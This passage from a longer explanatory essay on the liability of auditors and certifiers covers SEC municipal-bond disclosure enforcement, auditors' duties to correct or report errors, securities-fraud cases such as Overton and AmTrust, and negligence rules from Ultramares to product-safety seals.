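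City Securities should have been able to discover this easily. It had obtained the district's promise in 2005 and helped draft both official statements using its own standard wording. The firm's compliance manual included an instruction to check the public archives, but some staff did not know about it. Randy Ruhl, who supervised the department, knew that they were relying on what issuers told them.

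City Securities based its belief in the district's claim on the official statement itself and a signed certificate from the district attesting that the official statement was true. Both came from the district, so the certificate added no independent evidence. The judge in BarChris had rejected the same kind of reliance on management's answers. The SEC concluded that the firm could have "easily verified" the claim by looking in the public archives.

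When the SEC (2013) announced the charges that July, it said it had never before charged a municipal issuer with falsely claiming full compliance, or an underwriter with failing to check such a claim. All three parties settled without admitting or denying the findings. City Securities surrendered $279,446 in gains and interest and paid a $300,000 penalty. Ruhl paid about $38,000, and the SEC permanently barred him from supervisory jobs in the industry. The school district paid no fine, but it agreed to bring its filings up to date, train its staff and put a named person in charge of disclosure.

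The payments do not show how much a firm would pay for skipping the check alone, because the SEC had also accused City Securities of giving improper gifts to officials and billing issuers for unrelated expenses as printing costs. Those expenses included donations to issuers' favoured charities and 12 Chicago White Sox tickets. City Securities paid the money to the US Treasury, and $60,000 of the penalty then went to the MSRB, so the settlement did not compensate bondholders.

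The SEC charged City Securities under the main rule against securities fraud, which requires proof of intent or recklessness, and under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which does not. It used Section 17(a)(2) again for the underwriters it charged in 2015. Those cases were much easier to bring because the SEC could base them on the underwriters' carelessness and did not have to show that any bondholder had lost money.

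### An offer to the whole market

In a 2012 report on the municipal market, the SEC identified missed filings as a major problem for investors. Investigating thousands of old bond sales one at a time would have taken years, so on 10 March 2014 the SEC's Enforcement Division announced the Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation Initiative, which invited issuers and underwriters to report their own misstatements in exchange for standard settlement terms.

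According to Hunton's *SEC Introduces Continuing Disclosure Cooperation Initiative*, an underwriter that settled would pay $20,000 for each offering of up to $30 million that contained a material misstatement about past compliance, and $60,000 for each larger one, up to a total of $500,000. It would also hire an independent consultant to review its due diligence procedures. Issuers would pay no fine, but they would have to file their overdue reports, adopt disclosure policies and training, disclose the settlement in future official statements, and cooperate with any later investigation.

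According to JD Supra, the Enforcement Division said it would probably seek fines from issuers that did not report themselves, and higher fines from underwriters that did not report than from those that did. It did not promise leniency to individual officials or bankers, whose cases it would consider separately.

In July 2014 the SEC (2014) reduced the maximum to $250,000 for underwriters with annual revenue between $20 million and $100 million, and to $100,000 for those with less. It kept the underwriters' deadline of 10 September but gave issuers until 1 December.

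The search for violations went back much further than five years. The initiative covered roughly five years of bond sales, and the official statement for each sale had to cover the five years before it. A bank checking a 2010 official statement therefore needed to know what the issuer had filed since 2005. Before EMMA became the central archive in July 2009, issuers sent their filings to several separate repositories. The SEC acknowledged that the old system made some violations difficult to identify, and said that if it found such violations later, it would consider documented, good-faith efforts to find them.

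This seems to conflict with its claim that City Securities could easily have checked the archives in 2007, since those archives were the same repositories. The two statements can both be true because West Clark had filed nothing, and it is easier to notice that an issuer's file is empty than to establish from incomplete records that one report arrived four months late.

Underwriters and issuers also had reason to worry about each other. The law firm Foley & Lardner warned that an underwriter might report every potentially material misstatement to protect itself, and that the SEC could then use the report against an issuer that had stayed silent. Another law firm, Miller Canfield, pointed out that the underwriter did not have to warn the issuer first. A school district that thought its mistake was too small to report could not be sure that its underwriter would agree.

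The SEC reached its first settlement in July 2014, with Kings Canyon Joint Unified School District in California, over a 2010 bond offering. It then charged 36 underwriters in June 2015, 22 in September 2015 and 14 in February 2016. Together, these 72 firms had approximately 96 per cent of the municipal underwriting market, according to the SEC (2016). On 24 August 2016, the SEC announced settlements with 71 more issuers and other borrowers. The Bond Buyer's *SEC Issuer Settlements Show Widespread Pervasive Disclosure Problems* says they came from 45 states. These settlements brought the total, including Kings Canyon, to 144 respondents (SEC, 2016).

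The 36 firms in the first round paid $9.29 million between them, as Addleman reports in *Surge of Settlements Under the SEC's MCDC Initiative Casts Doubt* (2015). These were small sums for the largest banks. JPMorgan paid $500,000, a tiny fraction of its WorldCom settlement. City Securities also paid $250,000 in this round. It may still have learned from the West Clark case, because the round covered misstatements from 2010 to 2014 and the firm may have made its own before the 2013 settlement.

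### Were the failures trivial?

Many bond lawyers objected that the initiative covered mistakes that did not matter, and the SEC's cap on fines gave them a good argument. Miller Canfield observed that the cap gave underwriters an incentive to report potential misstatements whether or not they were material. A small firm reached its $100,000 maximum after reporting five small offerings. It could then report another fifty without a further fine, and each extra report protected it against a harsher penalty later.

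The penalties that the SEC (2015) published for the first round fit this account. Of the 36 firms, 24 paid exactly $100,000, $250,000 or $500,000, the three maximum penalties. Some firms' penalties for individual offerings may have added up to exactly $100,000, but most of the 24 had probably reported enough offerings to reach their cap. Once they reached it, they had no financial reason to argue that a particular late filing was immaterial.

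Issuers would pay no fine if they settled, but risked one if they refused and lost. In Bond Case Briefs' *GFOA Alert* (2016), the Government Finance Officers Association warned its members that they might have very little time to accept the SEC's terms after receiving them. Clark Hill's *SEC Settles Fraud Cases Against Municipal Issuers Under MCDC Initiative* found signs in the 71 issuer settlements that the SEC was taking a more aggressive view of what counted as material.

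The rule requires disclosure only of material failures, so an official statement can leave out a report that arrived a few days late without becoming misleading. Nobody established at what point between a few days' delay and West Clark's five years without filing a failure becomes material. All the underwriters and issuers settled, so no court had to decide whether their failures would have mattered to a reasonable investor.

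The SEC held that a record of missed filings matters even if the bonds are sound. A bondholder who wants to sell needs current financial information to know what the bond is worth, and a buyer of new bonds wants to know whether the issuer will supply it. When lawyers questioned the initiative's scale, the SEC pointed to how common the failures were. Andrew Ceresney, its enforcement director, said in September 2015 that many underwriters had failed to do adequate due diligence, and in 2016 he called issuers' failures "widespread and pervasive".

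This is convincing for an issuer that files nothing, but much less so for one that files a little late. The 96 per cent figure could mean that nearly every large underwriter had been careless, or that settling was so cheap that nearly all those with any doubt about their past sales decided to pay. Both are probably partly true. Underwriters do seem to have neglected a basic check that even City Securities' own manual required, but the number of settlements is a poor measure of how many investors received seriously misleading information.

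The SEC's announcements also contain little evidence that filing improved. Mary Jo White, who then chaired the SEC, said in June 2015 that the initiative had already brought significant improvements, and Ceresney said in August 2016 that it had increased compliance. Both were assessing their own programme, and neither announcement included the share of reports that issuers filed on time before and after March 2014. More issuers adopted written policies and more underwriters hired consultants because the settlements required it, but this does not show that bondholders received more reports or received them sooner.

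A researcher could measure this by using EMMA's records to compare the proportion of annual reports that arrived on time before and after the initiative. Issuers that expected to borrow again soon should have improved most, because the look-back matters only when an issuer publishes another official statement. A district that never sells another bond can keep breaking its promise without making a false statement about its compliance. If issuers that didn't expect to borrow again soon improved just as much, something other than fear of the look-back might explain the improvement.

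### What made the look-back enforceable

Because of the five-year limit, underwriters knew how far back to search. Without it, a bank selling a city's bonds might have had to examine every promise the city had made since 1995. The limit also let issuers recover from a mistake, since they don't have to disclose a bad year once five good ones have followed. But investors may not hear about an older failure, however serious it was.

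The underwriter was also checking something close to a yes-or-no fact, which was whether each issuer had kept its written promise to file a particular type of information by a particular date. The underwriter did not have to judge whether the issuer's accounts were fair. Hindsight was also much less of a problem, because a careful underwriter could have known on the day of the sale that a report was missing.

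Finally, the evidence was in a public archive that the issuer did not control. An underwriter could check it without asking the issuer for documents, and the SEC could later do the same by comparing the filing dates with the official statement. This is why City Securities had little defence, and why the rule worked less well for the years before EMMA. A look-back duty for AI auditors would need a similar record.

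Even with EMMA, compliance with some parts of the rule is easier to check than with others. A missing annual report is obvious because one is due every year, but an underwriter can spot a missing event notice only if it already knows that the event happened. Changes in credit ratings are public, but an underwriter may have no independent way to learn that a hospital quietly drew on its debt reserves, so it still has to question the issuer and look at the issuer's records.

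Parts of the rule that depend on judgement have also led to disputes. In September 2022 the SEC took action against four underwriters that had relied on the exemption for large-denomination bonds sold to a few sophisticated investors. The exemption requires underwriters to have a reasonable belief about their buyers, which an archive can't show. Frost Brown Todd's *A Closer Look at Rule 15c2-12 Exemptions Following Unprecedented SEC Enforcement Actions* explains that the four firms allegedly lacked that belief. Three settled, with penalties of $100,000 to $300,000, and the fourth contested the case.

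The archive also cannot show whether a report is true. An issuer that files false accounts on time every year has a clean filing record, because the five-year check tests only whether the issuer reported when it said it would. To find out whether the reports were accurate, the underwriter has to do the kind of investigation that the BarChris banks neglected.

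## What must an auditor do when an earlier report proves wrong?

An auditor can approve false accounts in good faith. Suppose an auditor signs a clean report in March 2022 on a manufacturer's accounts for 2021. In June the manufacturer sells new shares to the public, and the auditor consents to the use of its report. In May 2024 a former sales manager sends the auditor invoices suggesting that a tenth of the 2021 revenue came from customers who do not exist.

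A professional standard sets out how auditors should correct a report that proves wrong, and a federal statute adds duties if the client may have broken the law. An auditor can commit securities fraud by staying silent about the error, even if its original mistake was innocent.

### Correcting the report

The professional standard is *AS 2905*, issued by the auditors' regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). After the date of its report, an auditor has no duty to enquire further unless it receives new information that may affect the report. However, if the report appears in a registration statement, the auditor has further duties until the effective date. Peat Marwick failed to meet such duties in BarChris.

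When new information casts doubt on an earlier report, the auditor must first decide whether it would have investigated that information had it come up during the audit. It would surely have investigated a former manager's invoices, for example. It must then find out, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts already existed on the date of the report. It should discuss the matter with the client, going as high as the board if necessary, and ask for the client's help with the investigation.

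If the sales prove fictitious, the auditor considers whether it would have written a different report had it known, and whether anyone who would care about the false sales is still relying on the accounts. The manufacturer has published newer accounts since 2022, but American annual reports usually show three years of income, so the false 2021 figures are probably still in the latest one.

The auditor must then advise the client to tell the people relying on the accounts about the error. If the client can quickly work out the error's effect, it should issue revised accounts with a revised audit report. If its next accounts are almost ready, it can make the correction there. If it needs a long investigation, it should warn people immediately not to rely on the old accounts and publish the revised ones later. The client generally has to revise only its most recent accounts, even when the error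 comes from an earlier year. The auditor must satisfy itself that the client has taken the steps that apply.

If the client refuses to disclose the error, the auditor should notify every board member of the refusal and of what the auditor will do next. Unless its lawyer recommends otherwise, the auditor should then tell the client to stop associating the audit report with the accounts, and tell regulators and everyone it knows is relying on the report to stop relying on it. Auditors rarely know who a public company's shareholders are, so the PCAOB accepts that the only practical course will usually be to notify a regulator such as the SEC and ask it to make the matter public.

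The auditor's notice should be precise and factual, and should not comment on anyone's motives. If the client has obstructed the investigation, the auditor need not give details and can say that it has received information the client would not help to verify, and that its report is unreliable if the information is true. But it may do this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading.

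Letting the client speak first makes sense, since a false alarm from an auditor could ruin an honest company. But the standard sets no deadline for any of these steps. An auditor afraid of losing the client could spend months deciding whether the information is reliable, while investors keep buying.

A separate PCAOB standard, *AS 2901*, covers an auditor that realises it skipped a necessary procedure but has no indication that the accounts are wrong. Its replacement, due to take effect on 15 December 2026, applies unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the auditor's report. The new standard generally treats the report's inclusion in the company's latest required SEC filing as evidence that someone is relying on it. This test is easier to apply than the one in *AS 2905*, which leaves the auditor to judge who is still relying on the accounts.

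### When the client may have broken the law

Invented customers suggest a crime as well as an accounting error. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, covers illegal acts that an auditor comes across during an audit of a public company. It applies even if the auditor doesn't think that the act has a material effect on the accounts. The U.S. Code sets out the following sequence:

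1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it might affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the audit committee, a committee of the board, is adequately informed. If there is no such committee, the full board must be. The auditor can leave out acts that are clearly inconsequential.
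3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board, again as soon as practicable, if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.
4. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
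5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. Resigning does not remove the duty to report, because an auditor that resigns must also send the SEC its report by the same deadline.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor hasn't received a copy of that notice by then, it must give the SEC its report by the end of Wednesday.

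These deadlines are strict, but they start only when the auditor reports to the board, and the earlier steps have no fixed deadlines. A company can avoid the last steps by dealing with the problem properly when the audit committee hears of it. This gives managers a reason to act early, but it may also mean that the SEC never hears about some illegal acts.

Auditors might hesitate to accuse a client of breaking the law if the client or its shareholders could sue them for being wrong. Section 10A therefore protects an accounting firm from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it makes to the SEC under steps 4 and 5. The protection does not cover the earlier audit report, so investors can still sue over that. The text also does not extend it to a notice that the auditor sends under AS 2905. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to make the required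 report.

### When silence becomes fraud

In 2007 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided what an auditor owes people who are relying on its own mistaken report. Judge Easterbrook's view that accountants have no broad duty to "search and sing" does not settle that question.

The case concerned Direct Brokerage, a small stockbroking firm whose largest liability was payroll tax. Its 1998 accounts showed $248,899 owing, but its 1999 accounts showed none, even though the firm still had employees and their total pay had risen. Its auditor, Todman, approved the accounts each year from 1999 to 2002, and Todman's working papers contained no explanation for the missing tax. In February 2003 New York's tax authority demanded the payroll records, and it emerged that the firm had not filed or paid its payroll taxes for 1999 or 2000.

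By June 2003 Direct Brokerage owed more than $3 million in unpaid tax, interest and penalties, and was looking for new investors. One of them, David Overton, received the 2002 accounts with Todman's clean opinion. He put in $500,000 and lent another $1.5 million in January 2004. The business collapsed three months later. Overton alleged that Todman knew about the tax problem and the search for investors but did not withdraw its opinion.

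The trial judge dismissed the claim. Accounting Today's *A court expands accountants' liability* reports the judge's objection that Overton's rule would require a private company's auditor to notify an entire unknown class of people, indefinitely, whenever old accounts proved inaccurate. Straub (2007), in *Overton v. Todman & Co*, reversed the decision. He held that an auditor can commit securities fraud by failing to take reasonable steps to correct or withdraw a certified opinion that was false or misleading when issued. Liability requires that the auditor later learned of the problem or was reckless in not learning of it, and that it knew or should have known that potential investors were relying on the opinion. The investor must also prove the other elements of fraud.

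This largely answers the trial judge's objection. The auditor must take reasonable steps but need not find every reader, and under AS 2905 a notice to regulators will often be enough. Straub also limited the duty to correcting statements that were false when made. He did not decide whether auditors must also update statements that were true when made. If the manufacturer's factory had burned down in 2023, its 2021 accounts would have been out of date but not false, so the ruling would not have required the auditor to correct them.

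An auditor's duty to correct also covers only its own opinion and the accounts it certified. A month before Overton, the Second Circuit ruled for Deloitte in a case about its client Warnaco, a clothing company. According to Flumenbaum and Karp's *Auditor Fails to Plead Primary Violation, Loss Causation* (2007), the court held that Deloitte was not liable for quarterly statements it had not audited.

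The court decided only that Overton's allegations, if true, were enough to sue on. *Omnicare*, the 2015 decision that helped PwC in the Bloom Energy case, later held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. An honest auditor might therefore answer a claim like Overton's by arguing that its report was never false and needs no correction. That argument may not work, because Straub's rule also covers false figures in the accounts that the auditor certified.

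### Why fraud is harder to prove

Only investors who can trace their securities to a defective registration statement can sue under Section 11. People who buy existing shares on the stock exchange usually have to sue under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud. The American Bar Association's *Accounting Firms Face Increased Exposure to Securities Fraud Claims* (2025) lists the elements they must allege in detail: a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with buying or selling securities, reliance on the misstatement, and a loss it caused.

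Scienter is a serious obstacle because a poor audit is not enough to prove it. In March 2026 a New York federal court dismissed a suit against Ernst & Young firms over audits of Brooge, an oil storage company accused of recording sham payments from an affiliate as revenue. The investors argued that the auditor could not have believed its own clean opinion because it had noted risks of fraud and insolvency. According to King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Grants EY Member Firms' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the judge reasoned instead that an auditor that finds points of concern, considers them and then approves the accounts appears to have been doing its job. Working papers that record doubts can therefore protect an auditor if they also show how it resolved them.

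An auditor that discovers an error and stays silent can no longer say that it didn't know. An investor then has to prove only what the auditor knew when it stayed silent, not what it knew when it signed the report.

Investors also have to show that the auditor itself committed the fraud. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting securities fraud. The defendant was a bank that served as trustee for bonds issued by a local authority in Colorado. It had received warnings that the land securing the bonds might have lost value, but agreed to postpone an independent review until after another bond sale. The authority then defaulted. The Court held that a defendant must itself make a material misstatement or omission, or commit a manipulative act. In 1995 Congress gave the SEC express power to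 pursue aiders and abettors, but did not give investors the same power.

This matters for auditors because they often influence statements they do not publish. In a 1998 case that Straub discusses, an investor alleged that Ernst & Young had orally approved false figures, which its client then put in a press release. The claim failed because the release described the figures as unaudited and did not mention the auditor.

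The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). It held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement, including its content and whether and how to communicate it, "makes" that statement. An investment adviser had allegedly helped write false prospectuses for its mutual funds, but it had not made the statements in them because the funds were legally separate and had issued the prospectuses. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter. By the same reasoning, an auditor makes the statements in its own report but not those in the client's accounts, even if it suggested some of their wording.

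*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of this gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors false statements, supplied by his boss, about a client's assets. Under *Janus* he had not "made" the statements, but he knew they were false and sent them intending to deceive. The Supreme Court held that this could violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. An auditor that knowingly passes a client's false accounts to investors could be liable on the same basis. One that only reviews the accounts, without sending them to investors, probably would not be. The SEC brought the case, and unlike private investors, it does not have to prove that anyone relied on the falsehood.

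Large recoveries from auditors are rare because plaintiffs face so many hurdles. After six years of litigation, Deloitte agreed to a $34 million settlement with shareholders of Scana, a utility that abandoned a nuclear power project. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) calls it one of the largest settlements of an auditor class action in a decade.

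### A false statement about the audit itself

An audit report contains a statement about the client's accounts and another about the auditor's own work, usually that the auditor conducted its audit "in accordance with the standards of the PCAOB". The second statement can be false even if the accounts are accurate. A long dispute over the insurer AmTrust and its auditor, BDO, concerns whether investors can sue over a false one.

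In April 2017 AmTrust restated five years of results. It had recorded much of its extended-warranty revenue at the time of sale instead of over the life of the contracts, and some staff bonuses in the wrong year. It had overstated its 2015 net income by more than 11 per cent. BDO had audited the accounts from 2013 to 2015.

The investors complained mainly about how BDO had done the 2013 audit. They alleged that the partner in charge, Richard Bertuglia, released the report before his team had finished its checks, and that he and another partner signed working papers they had not read. Staff allegedly loaded unfinished documents into the firm's system to get the right time stamp and completed some of the work later. They then decided that the audit report did not need changing, but did not correct the records to show when they had done the work. The Wall Street Journal exposed this in April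 2017, and the price of AmTrust's securities fell.

The Second Circuit at first ruled for BDO in August 2023. As King & Spalding reported, it held that the investors had not linked BDO's claim about its audit to any error in AmTrust's accounts, and that the claim was "so general" that a reasonable investor would not depend on it. The investors asked for a rehearing, and the court invited the SEC's opinion. The SEC argued in February 2024 that investors rely on such claims even though the wording is standard, and that a false one matters whether or not the accounts contain errors.

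The Second Circuit changed its mind in *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024). Judge Lohier reasoned that BDO could not have issued a clean opinion without certifying that it had followed the standards, and that the absence of a clean opinion would have alerted investors to possible problems. The false certification therefore exposed investors to the risk that the accounts were unreliable, and they did not have to link the certification to particular errors.

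This view is better than the court's first ruling, which would have made the statement nearly worthless. A standard phrase can carry important information because everyone knows what it means, and an investor who cannot inspect an audit has little else to rely on.

BDO asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the Second Circuit had made every false claim of compliance material. The main American accounting body agreed that audit opinions matter to investors, but feared that courts would treat any departure from the standards, however small, as material. The investors replied in their *Brief in Opposition* (2025) that the court had ruled only on the facts before it. The judges did hold only that these investors had adequately alleged materiality, but Lohier's reasoning starts from something true of every clean audit report, so it will be difficult to confine to one case. The Supreme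 Court declined to hear BDO's appeal on 6 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *BDO Denied Chance to Press Auditor Liability at High Court*, 2025).

The scienter requirement still protects auditors that make honest mistakes. The Second Circuit let the claim proceed because the investors alleged that senior BDO staff knew the audit fell short and hid it. The court did not require them to show that BDO had meant to help AmTrust deceive anyone. *Janus* did not block the claim, because BDO conceded that Bertuglia had made the statement. The investors' Section 11 claim against BDO might have avoided the question of scienter, but they raised that claim on appeal only in a footnote, and the court treated it as abandoned.

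AmTrust agreed in 2026 to pay $19 million to investors in two of its offerings, and Kessler Topaz's *AmTrust Financial Services, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action* lists a final hearing for 19 November. The fraud case against BDO continues, and Law360's *In re AMTRUST FINANCIAL SERVICES, INC. SECURITIES LITIGATION* reported in August 2026 that the judge had allowed investors to sue BDO as a class. He held that their common questions about liability outweighed the need to calculate individual damages, according to an article republished by Robbins Geller (2026), the investors' law firm. Those damages may be hard to calculate because the restatement and the news about the audit came out in the same month, and BDO can argue that the restatement caused most of the fall in price.

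### How long investors have to sue

Each type of claim must meet two deadlines. The shorter one starts when investors discover the wrong, or when reasonably diligent investors would have. The longer one, called a statute of repose, runs from the defendant's act or from the sale, whether or not anyone has discovered the wrong.

| Claim | Deadline after discovery | Statute of repose |
|---|---|---|
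| Section 11 | One year | Three years after the public offering |
| Fraud under Rule 10b-5 | Two years | Five years after the violation |

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor stays silent, and in August 2024 a newspaper reveals both the invented customers and the auditor's silence. Investors who bought in the June 2022 offering have until June 2025 to sue under Section 11, because the three-year limit from the offering ends before the one-year limit from discovery. Investors have until August 2026 to sue on the claim that the auditor's silence was fraudulent. If the newspaper had published in July 2025 instead, the Section 11 claim would have expired before investors knew they had one.

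Courts apply these limits strictly. In 2017 the Supreme Court rejected a California pension fund's claim against underwriters of Lehman Brothers' bonds because the fund sued more than three years after the offerings, even though other investors had started a class action in time. The Brooge investors sued on 17 December 2024, two days short of five years after they acquired their shares. King & Spalding explains that the court in their case counted the five years from the auditor's allegedly wrongful statement or omission rather than from the purchase, so the investors were too late to sue over the audit report on the 2017 and 2018 accounts.

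The five-year statute of repose spares auditors from defending work that nobody remembers, but it also protects those who hide their mistakes for long enough. The Wall Street Journal exposed BDO's audit about three years after BDO issued its report. If the cover-up had lasted a little over two years longer, a new claim based on that report would have been too late. Investors could try to use Overton's theory to argue that the violation was the auditor's later silence and that the five years began then.

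None of these deadlines determines how many past years an auditor must examine. The municipal-bond look-back covers the five years before a new bond sale and determines which failures the issuer must disclose. The fraud statute of repose bars lawsuits filed more than five years after the defendant's conduct. AS 2905 has no look-back period. An auditor with no new information need not reopen last year's work, but one that learns in 2029 of a serious error in its 2022 report must still act if anyone is relying on the report, even if investors can no longer sue over it.

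## Who can sue a certifier outside securities law?

Section 11 and Rule 10b-5 protect people who buy or sell securities. They do not cover a bank that makes an ordinary loan after reading audited accounts, or a patient whose implant carries a safety mark. Such claimants usually have to sue for negligence, which requires showing that the certifier owed them a duty of care. Courts limit that duty narrowly when the claimant has only lost money, and recognize it more readily when someone has been physically injured.

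### The rubber importer's 32 certificates

Cardozo (1931), writing as chief judge of New York's highest court, set the starting point for American law on financial loss in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, for 1923. Touche knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the certified balance sheet to banks and other creditors, so it supplied 32 numbered copies, but it did not know who would receive them. One went to Ultramares, a finance company that had refused to lend without a certified balance sheet. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent and went bankrupt in January 1925. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

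The audit was poor. A Stern employee wrote $706,843 of invented customer debts into the ledger, more than doubling the total. A junior auditor included the figure, assuming that someone would verify it later, but apparently nobody did. The 17 invoices behind the figure had no shipping numbers or customer order numbers. The auditors also learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once, and accepted an employee's explanation.

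Cardozo agreed that a jury could find this negligent, but held that Touche owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Otherwise, he reasoned, one careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers were liable to the buyer because the purpose of the job was to inform that buyer. Touche, by contrast, had worked mainly for Stern's benefit, and Stern could show the result to anyone.

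He also objected that lawyers who certify that a bond is valid, and companies that insure the ownership of land, would face the same liability to strangers. And if anyone misled by a careless statement could sue, he argued, courts would have had no reason to spend so long requiring proof of dishonesty in fraud cases. He thought a change that large had to come from the legislature. Congress made it for buyers in public offerings two years later, when it enacted Section 11.

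The famous phrase only partly fits the facts. Touche supplied a fixed number of copies and knew what they were for, and its exposure depended on how much lenders would advance to one rubber importer. But each copy could support many loans, and Touche had no control over their size or number.

Cardozo held that auditors were still liable for fraud, and he ordered a new trial on that claim. Touche had certified that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books and that, in its opinion, the balance sheet gave a true view of the company. The first was a statement of fact. An auditor that claims to know a fact when it doesn't can be liable for deceit, even if it believed the fact was true. Auditors now state their conclusions about the accounts as opinions, which is how PwC won the Bloom Energy case.

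### Which lenders can sue now?

Courts have since adopted several competing rules. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a furniture maker's accounts, which hide the company's insolvency. A bank reads them, lends the company $2 million and loses all of it. Whether the bank can sue the auditor depends on the jurisdiction and on what the auditor knew about the loan.

New York's rule remains close to Cardozo's. Under the near-privity test, which the state's highest court set out in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), the auditor must have known that the accounts were for a particular purpose and that this specific bank would rely on them. The auditor must also have done something to link itself to the bank, such as discussing the accounts with the bank's staff.

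Many other states follow Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Section 552 protects a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to inform, or knows that its client intends to inform. The auditor doesn't have to know their names, but it must know roughly what kind of transaction the accounts are meant to influence.

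New Jersey went much further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The Rosenblums had sold their business for shares in Giant Stores, relying on accounts audited by Touche Ross. The accounts were false and the shares became worthless. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone who foreseeably receives the accounts from the client for a proper business purpose. It reasoned that auditors could insure against the risk and spread the cost among their clients. New Jersey's legislature replaced this rule with a much narrower one in 1995.

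California's Supreme Court refused to make auditors liable for negligence to everyone who might foreseeably rely on their reports in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which concerned investors in the failed computer maker Osborne. It let only the client sue for ordinary negligence and limited negligent misrepresentation claims to people the auditor had meant to influence, broadly as in Section 552. The court pointed out that the client writes the accounts and controls who sees them, and that lenders and investors can protect themselves. A bank can investigate the borrower, charge more interest, or pay the auditor to accept responsibility to it. In an opinion excerpted in Harvard's *Economic Harm*, Massachusetts's highest court also stressed the client's control and refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an audit report.

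Britain's leading case is *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo owned shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and bought the rest after reading its audited accounts. It alleged that Fidelity's reported profit of £1.3 million was really a loss. The House of Lords held that a duty of care requires foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and that imposing the duty be fair, just and reasonable. The judges concluded that the law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise the directors as a group, not so that individual shareholders can decide whether to buy more shares.

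Applied to the bank's $2 million, the rules give these results:

| Rule | The auditor knew only that lenders might see the accounts | The auditor knew the client wanted a $2 million bank loan, but not from which bank | The auditor knew this bank would rely on the accounts and sent them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity (New York) | No | No | Yes |
| Known user (Section 552) | No | Yes | Yes |
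| Foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Bily* (California) | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Caparo* (UK) | No | Possibly | Yes, unless the auditor disclaimed responsibility |

Where the answer in the table is yes, the bank still has to prove that the auditor was careless and that the bank reasonably relied on the accounts.

*Bily*'s argument that third parties can protect themselves is convincing for a bank negotiating a large loan, but much weaker for someone who can neither bargain nor inspect what the certifier inspected.

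Under another part of Section 552, someone with a public duty to supply information is liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to benefit, for the kinds of transaction in which it is meant to protect them. A statute that requires an audit might therefore widen the group that can sue. It might not if courts interpret the audit's purpose narrowly, as the judges did for the compulsory audit in *Caparo*. Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by stating whom the audit is for.

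### When the product hurts someone

Cardozo had contrasted Touche's certificate with a carelessly made car. A car manufacturer can be liable to an injured person with whom it has no contract because a defective car is physically dangerous, whereas an accountant's certificate is only words. But some certifications are meant to keep dangerous products off the market, and later courts had to decide whether the certifier is liable when those certifications are wrong.

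Section 324A of the Restatement deals with anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they perform it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they can be liable when at least one of these conditions is met:

- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken on a duty that their client owed to the injured person.
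- The harm occurred because the client or the injured person relied on them.

A factory might hire an inspector to check its boiler and cancel its own weekly checks as a result. If the inspector misses a crack and the boiler explodes, an injured worker can argue that the factory relied on the inspector. This argument fails if the factory had never checked the boiler and would have kept running it without the inspection. The worker would then have to show that the inspector made the boiler more dangerous or took over the factory's own duty to keep its workers safe.

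In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this reasoning to product testing. A fire extinguisher had exploded, and the injured plaintiff sued Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design. The court let the negligence claim proceed even though the plaintiff had no contract with the laboratory.

*Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) concerned a looser kind of approval, the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. Zayda Hanberry bought shoes advertised with the seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. A California appeals court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst argued that its seal only expressed an opinion, but the court replied that Hearst had presented itself as having special knowledge and had lent its seal for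 its own profit. This approach gives experts less protection for their opinions than the one that later helped PwC.

The same court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. Testing samples can support an endorsement of a shoe's design and materials, but it can't show that every pair is free of manufacturing faults. The judges left the risk of individual defects with the companies that made and sold the shoes.

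Courts have better reasons to protect people who are injured than lenders who lose money. A shopper cannot renegotiate the price of shoes to reflect how well a laboratory tested them, and money does not fully repair an injury. But even if only injured people can sue, a seal on a popular product can expose a certifier to claims from hundreds of thousands of people.

### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

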